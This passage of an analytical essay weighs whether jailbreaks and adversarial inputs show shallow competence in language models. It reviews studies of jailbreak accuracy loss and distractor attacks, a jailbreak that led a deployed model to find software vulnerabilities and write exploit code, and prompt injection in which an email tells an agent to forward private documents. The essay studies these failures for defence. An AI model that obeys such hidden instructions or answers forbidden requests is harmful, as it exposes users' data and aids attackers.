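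This distinction would matter less if jailbroken models usually gave bad answers, because the safeguard and the skill would then fail together. Two groups have measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, and they reached different conclusions about the strongest models.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name. It is hard to measure on dangerous requests, because few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. The researchers therefore made harmless subjects forbidden. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, used eight known attacks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. If B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, then

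jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right under a jailbreak pays a tax of 50%.

Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst cut it by 92% in mathematics. To test the real safeguards of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded school mathematics problems to mention dangerous goods, and the attacks cut the model's accuracy by up to 26%. To check that odd wording alone was not to blame, they also reworded the same problems to mention unicorns and potions, and kept only those that the model could still solve.

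The attacks reduced accuracy in larger Llama models at least as much as in smaller ones. This gives some support to the view that the models' competence is shallow, because a skill that collapses when a question is presented in an unusual form may depend on the usual form.

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic revised this finding in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) when it reasoned for as long as possible. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every test than Sonnet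 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that required reasoning. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the test that depended most on reasoning, and by 12.0% on the test that depended most on recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer, agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average, even for a version of Opus 4.6. Jailbreaks that cause small losses on exam questions may therefore cause larger ones on long tasks.

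The two papers used different models and mostly different attacks, so capability alone may not explain why their results differ. But Zhu and colleagues also compared weak and strong models under the same attacks, and the strong ones nearly always lost less performance. All five models came from the company that employed the researchers. AISI similarly found that jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. Jailbreaks mostly leave the strongest models' skills intact, so they are poor evidence that the models lacked those skills.

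### Is missing a disguised request a failure of understanding?

A sceptic can reply that refusing harmful requests is also a task. A chemist who understood what a stranger was planning would refuse to help however the stranger phrased the question. A model that refuses a plain request but answers the same request in disguise has apparently not understood its purpose.

The results from Zhu and colleagues count against the simplest version of this objection. Most of their jailbreaks disguised the text of the question, so a model had to recover the question before it could answer. In transcripts of three models on GPQA Diamond, success at recovering the hidden question was closely correlated with success at answering it (0.79). A model that answers a disguised question correctly has worked out what the question is but failed to apply the rule against answering it.

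Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 explanation by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt that traces jailbreaks to two causes. One is a conflict between goals. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. The model may then answer a request even though it recognizes that the request is forbidden, in which case the fault is in its priorities rather than its understanding.

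The other cause is that refusal training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its skills. The model has learned to refuse requests that look a certain way, when its developer wanted it to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. KataGo's supposed rule for counting liberties has the same fault. Although the sceptic has a good point here, the shallow competence is competence at refusing. A high refusal rate on plain requests overstates how well the model recognises harm, but that is no reason to doubt its knowledge of chemistry.

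Sometimes a jailbreak exploits a weakness in a separate filter rather than in the model. The most effective jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested got past Anthropic's filters 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the protected models' accuracy by less than 5%. The filters failed to detect the attack, while the models could still read and answer the questions. Anyone who uses a jailbreak as evidence of poor understanding has to rule out both a weak filter and a conflict of goals.

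### Changes that should not matter

The closer counterpart to the ring attack is to change a problem without changing the right answer, or at least the right method. A model that fails after such a change has failed at the task itself.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports an early and extreme case, in which researchers reduced a question-answering system's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3% by adding irrelevant phrases to the questions. The phrases contained words such as "not" and "same", which the system used as cues for choosing an operation. Phrases made of words that it mostly ignored only reduced accuracy to 27.1%. This is strong evidence of shallow competence, because the researchers identified the cues the system relied on and showed that these changed its answers even when they were irrelevant to the question.

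Language models were far better than that by 2024, but in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found a milder form of the problem. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 ways and tested 25 models, 21 of which scored higher on the original problems than on a typical altered set. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, and larger for several small models.

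Then the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are slightly smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

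Clauses like this cut the accuracy of the worst-affected model by about 65%, and they significantly reduced the accuracy of even o1-preview, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, often didn't help, although a few models improved a great deal. Newer models lost more accuracy than older ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

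They also suggested that models may learn to use every number in a problem because the school problems they train on rarely contain irrelevant information. That explanation makes the failure look less fundamental. Like the failure of Marcus's even-number networks, it would come from a gap in the training data, which developers could fill.

Memorisation is another possible cause. If a test question has leaked into the training data, a model can recall the answer, and it will do worse once someone changes the numbers or the wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that at least 13.8% of the questions in the MMLU exam have leaked in this way. When its researchers reworded questions from the exam, the accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. Recalling a memorised answer is shallow competence. It inflated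 the models' scores noticeably, and badly in some subjects, but the models kept most of their accuracy after the rewording.

### Cats and mathematics

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for irrelevant sentences that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. Using a method they called CatAttack, they looked for changes that fooled DeepSeek V3, then tried them on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons before it answers. They settled on three additions: advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question that suggests a wrong answer.

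One example is the chance of getting at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. The other ten flips must then include at least eight heads, which happens in 56 of 1,024 equally likely cases, or 7/128. When the remark about cats was added, the model's answer changed to 7/32, four times the correct value.

The abstract describes an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer, but the effect was small in absolute terms. R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers reached 8%.

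Even the tripling is weaker evidence than it looks, because a problem counts as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. If the chance of an error on a single try is 1.5%, three independent tries with nothing added would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. Errors probably cluster on the same hard problems, so the true figure should be lower, but comparing three tries with one still makes the attack look more effective than it is.

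The results for each addition on its own are more informative. The suggested wrong answer doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving raised it by 70%. The remark about cats, which gave the paper its name, did not raise it, although according to the abstract that sentence more than doubled a model's errors.

R1 therefore still solved over 95% of the problems, whereas KataGo lost 97% of its games to the ring adversary. The comparison favors R1, because the Go adversary trained against KataGo itself, while these sentences came from a search against a different model. When Rajeev and colleagues altered each problem separately, with up to 20 attempts, they fooled DeepSeek V3 on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved. Of those changes, 114 also led R1 to a different answer. But a manual check suggested that only about half of these were genuine mistakes, because many of the changes had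 altered the meaning of the problem.

Longer reasoning helps with this kind of distraction, as the arithmetic tests in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* showed. The attacker could write anything in a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. One of the attacker's aims was to make the model answer 42 instead of solving the problem.

Newer models have also caught up with people on some trick questions. On SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 such questions, the average human score is 83.7%, based on only nine participants. The claim on the test's website that people outscored every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out, presumably because a newer model has passed the human score.

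Language models still have some blind spots in text. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 questions designed to be very easy for people but to trap a model that answers by habit. Across several attempts by eight Claude and GPT models, every model always got ten of the questions right, and none ever got three of the others right. No human group took the test, so it is uncertain how easy those three questions are for people.

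### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The best recent evidence comes from Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which collected 544 questions that should be easy for people and tested 18 models on them in November 2026. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

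The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations on it (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This allowed the researchers to measure separately whether a model can answer a question at all and whether it keeps getting that question and its variations right. A normal test score combines the two.

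On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. With four tries, they could solve every family of four questions. But when a family counted only if the model got all four right every time, the five averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

The strict measure's definition suggests that a model must answer each of a family's four questions correctly four times, giving 16 correct answers in all. A model that erred at random on 3% of its answers would do this for only about 61% of families, because 0.97^16 is about 0.61. The actual figure is 86%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. They look more like particular weak spots than random lapses, as shallow competence would predict.

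However, a model that sometimes solves a question does not entirely lack the ability. Luck could explain one correct count of coffee mugs, but not 96% on a single try. These models have the skill but apply it unreliably. KataGo's ring problem was more severe, because in some positions it chose a losing move even after a billion visits.

### How the questions were chosen

The exam over-represents easy questions that models get wrong. To be included, an original question had to make at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fail at least once in four tries. The selection took place in May and June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and relatable, and that a failure on it would look absurd. The results therefore don't mean that the best models get 3% of easy questions wrong. Their error rate on a random selection of everyday questions would presumably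 be much lower.

The selection also makes it hard to measure progress since the spring. Suppose each of the five models gets a question wrong 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance of at least one error across 20 tries, so the question would probably meet that requirement even though the models nearly always answer it correctly. A later model could score 95% on such questions without being any better.

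The exam also doesn't show that people would be perfectly consistent. Someone who can count coffee mugs will sometimes miss one when tired. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower standard than getting 16 answers right in a row.

Selection also affects the types of error. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. But 316 of the 544 questions (58%) included a picture, so visual errors were more common than the mix of questions would suggest, though by less than the 73% implies.

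### Which failures shrink as models improve?

Irrelevant changes to text problems mostly cause fewer failures than they used to. In 2018, a few meaningless words could ruin a system's performance. In 2024, an extra clause still did serious damage to leading models, but changing the numbers hardly affected the best of them. By 2025, a strong reasoning model made only a few more mistakes when given irrelevant sentences. These tests used different problems and different kinds of change, so they don't form a single trend line, and newer models had larger losses in GSM-Symbolic, so progress was not smooth. Still, the evidence is consistent with the view that better training and longer reasoning reduce this weakness, whereas jailbreak resistance is only weakly linked to capability.

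Consistency also seems to improve with capability. Across the 18 models tested on Humanity's First Exam, the gap between the share of problems a model solved at least once in four tries and the share it solved all four times ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. For the top five models, the gap was at most 19.5 points. Some of that pattern is inevitable because the models are ranked by their results on the same exam, but GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the smallest gap, is also among the most capable models on other measures.

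Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. A likely reason is that a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong facts, much as KataGo's search starts from a faulty evaluation of a ring. The failures are concentrated in a few abilities, such as judging position and counting objects, and they occur without an attacker. Visual perception is therefore the best current example of shallow competence in leading models, even though models of the same generation are proving famous theorems.

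All these models answered questions chosen before the test, so the results are closer to those of a fixed attack than an adaptive one. Google has started a public contest, running until 15 December 2026, to find everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Those questions will be a harder test of how much the strongest models' weaknesses have shrunk.

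## Does fragility limit what capable systems can be trusted to do?

Language models have kept improving even though testers have kept jailbreaking them, but their fragility could still limit how people use them. A company might let a model answer ordinary customers but refuse to expose it to people who would profit from its mistakes.

### What a rare failure costs

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent approve refunds. The agent wrongly approves one request in 1,000, and each mistake costs the shop $200. Over 10,000 requests from honest customers, the shop should expect ten mistakes and a loss of $2,000, which may be far less than it saves in wages.

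A fraudster can cause a much larger loss at the same failure rate by trying many wordings and reusing one that works. If each wording has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The fraudster can then send that wording 1,000 times and collect $200,000.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. Let k be the number of times the attacker can use a successful method before someone blocks it, and L the loss per use. Then

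expected loss = [1 − (1 − p)^n] × k × L

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a method keeps working until someone blocks it. With p at 1 in 1,000 throughout, it gives these results:

| Situation | Attempts | Uses before repair | Loss per use | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on the attacker | 3,000 | 1,000 | $200 | $190,000 |
| Quick repair | 3,000 | 10 | $200 | $1,900 |
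| Quick repair and a limit on attempts | 20 | 10 | $200 | $40 |
| Limit on attempts, but one success is a disaster | 20 | 1 | $1 billion | $20 million |

Repairing faults quickly prevents 99% of the loss, even though the agent is as easy to fool as before. Limiting each account to 20 attempts also helps, unless the fraudster opens 150 accounts. Neither measure is enough when a single successful attack would be a disaster, because the damage is done before anyone can repair the fault. The ceiling on use should therefore be low for tasks like protecting knowledge of biological weapons, while tasks like approving small refunds may have no ceiling.

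### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of a jailbreak keeping a capable model out of use began in June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so skilled at hacking. It gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first, as *The Deferral Trap* describes.

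On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of those safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

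The US government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order barred access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

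Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company objected to the recall of a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, also thought the order made little sense, given the government's stated aim of staying ahead of China. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous the underlying model was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release."

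Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests of how much the jailbreak could help an attacker. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence with it. If the tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

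The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence. Anthropic describes what changed but doesn't set out formal conditions for lifting the controls. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that filters conversations and stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

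The 99% figure measures success against a fixed attack, so it is little help in predicting success against new techniques. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The government therefore allowed Fable 5 to return without anyone having shown that it was robust.

### A different outcome for GPT-5.6

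On 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking. Kahn and Emily Forlini judged these at least as severe as Fable 5's reported jailbreak, which was narrow. OpenAI published the institute's findings with the release.

Timing may explain some of the difference. The institute reported its jailbreaks before release, so OpenAI could work on blocking them, whereas Fable 5 was already in public use when the government heard about Amazon's technique. Even so, the two cases don't fit a simple rule that more serious weaknesses lead to tighter limits on use. A model's fragility matters, but so do when the weakness is discovered and which officials hear about it.

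Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Fortune that people should treat the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks as neither catastrophic nor irrelevant. She worried more that attackers were finding weaknesses faster while defenders still relied on people to decide what matters and what they can repair. In the refund example, attempts are increasing and repairs are not speeding up to match.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

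Developers as well as governments have held models back. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

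In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and to improve its alignment. News reports often merged the two decisions. The release pause is better evidence about a use ceiling because it applies to models that Anthropic could otherwise sell, rather than to one that doesn't exist yet.

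The pause is good evidence, because a company that wants to sell its models gave up sales for this reason. It also suggests that safeguards have to improve as models become more capable. Filters that were adequate for one model may not be for the next, because a jailbreak of the stronger model could do more damage. If the loss from a jailbreak (L) grows, its probability (p) has to fall to keep the expected loss the same.

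### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A jailbreak requires a user who wants the model to misbehave. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which can harm a user who has done nothing wrong. An agent that sorts email has to read messages from strangers. One message may contain an instruction to forward private documents to another address, and the agent may obey it as though it came from the user.

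The weakness comes from how language models take in text. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of words. Developers train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will. The agent also can't ignore every instruction in the text it reads, because users often ask it to follow some of them, such as the steps in a document.

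Limiting or banning accounts does little against this kind of attack, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company. One web page with a hidden instruction can reach every agent that visits it, so further attempts take almost no extra effort.

Attack success rates have fallen, but not to zero. In the 2025 agent contest, which included hidden instructions as well as direct requests, about one attack in 30 succeeded. That November, Anthropic reported in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* that an attacker that adapted its attempts had a success rate of about 1% against the company's browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic called even 1% a meaningful risk. Neither figure describes the agents of late 2026, which have access to more of their users' accounts.

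The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will completely fix prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) compares it with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into website forms. Programmers solved that problem by making databases keep commands and data strictly apart. Language models have no such separation, so the centre advised developers to reduce the chance and impact of an attack rather than count on a cure. It added that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which comes close to stating the use ceiling. In December 2025, OpenAI took a similar view, comparing prompt injection to scams and saying it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

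Neither organisation concluded that people should stop using agents. A developer can stop an agent from sending messages after it has read a stranger's text, or require the user to approve each payment. The agent is still just as easy to mislead, but it can do less harm. It is also less useful, because people want agents partly so that they don't have to approve every step.

### How companies live with the weakness

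The best argument against a strict use ceiling is that people already use fragile systems on a very large scale. A known weakness has rarely been enough on its own to keep a model off the market. The company that released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people said it could not make the model fully robust. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it said people would discover new jailbreaks.

Companies rely on several layers of defence. Anthropic, for example, trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers during conversations and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. These layers do not fail independently, because a disguise that fools one may also fool the next. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would let through only one attack in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same attacks.

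Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Many jailbreaks shift what a classifier allows only slightly, so a successful attacker may reach only material within this margin and nothing dangerous. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and as a result the model refuses some reasonable requests from honest users.

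Rapid repair depends on someone reporting the problem and the developer acting on the report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes this process as unreliable even for FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. A jailbreak could therefore be used many more times before repair than it would be if the process were reliable.

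Severity ratings are meant to settle such disputes. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could learn it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may not lower the final rating, but may raise it if the formula understates the danger.

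Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have rated high. A jailbreak that got a model to do exactly the same thing today would rate 0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. Amazon's technique would presumably rate low for the same reason, if weaker models really could do what Fable 5 did.

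Anthropic had lost a product for 19 days, so it had a clear interest in a scale that rates its own case as minor. An industry-wide scale would be more credible. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, set up by leading AI companies, proposed a rating system modelled on the one used for software security flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of use, much like Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members would still be rating weaknesses in their own products. But a shared scale, agreed before the next dispute, would make it harder for a government to recall a model over a trivial jailbreak or for a company to dismiss a serious one.

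### Lasting limits or delays?

Limits on access to whole models have mostly been short. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after the harms it feared had failed to appear, and The Decoder suggests it did so partly because alternatives were already available. Mythos Preview stayed private, but a model from the same line with stronger safeguards reached the public within about two months.

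Limits on particular tasks have lasted longer. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block requests to write code that exploits vulnerabilities or to help with penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. Both are everyday work for these professionals, and the underlying model is very good at them. Anthropic says it will keep blocking such requests until it can better restrict them to people it can trust. Here fragility does keep a skilled system from doing useful work, because the classifiers can't reliably distinguish an honest tester from a criminal who describes the same job.

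However, Anthropic lets its Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 for defensive security work with fewer safeguards. The underlying model has the same weaknesses, but the partners are few and known to the company. The use ceiling therefore depends on both the task and who can access the system. Better checks on users could raise it even if models never become robust. They would not help against hidden instructions, because in those attacks the user is honest and the attacker is a stranger who wrote text the agent has to read.

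### Does holding models back slow capability?

A use ceiling could also slow progress indirectly. A company that can't sell its best model earns less to spend on the next one, and the people who repair its safeguards are not building models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares still rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect a heavy cost.

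A company can keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Limits on release make publicly available models lag behind the best ones, but they don't reduce what the best ones can do.

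Delays to training or research could have more effect, although estimates differ. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thought that figure slightly too low. Their assessments differ because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over its rivals, but the field as a whole loses much less time, since research continues while the training run waits.

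Lifland expected more from a rule against using a new model for AI research right after training it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland's forecasting model predicts would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, for which the predicted delay is about two months. Both predicted delays are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

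Such delays are not a ceiling on progress. Companies and governments decide on them and can reverse them, and the delayed models are more capable than the ones already on sale.
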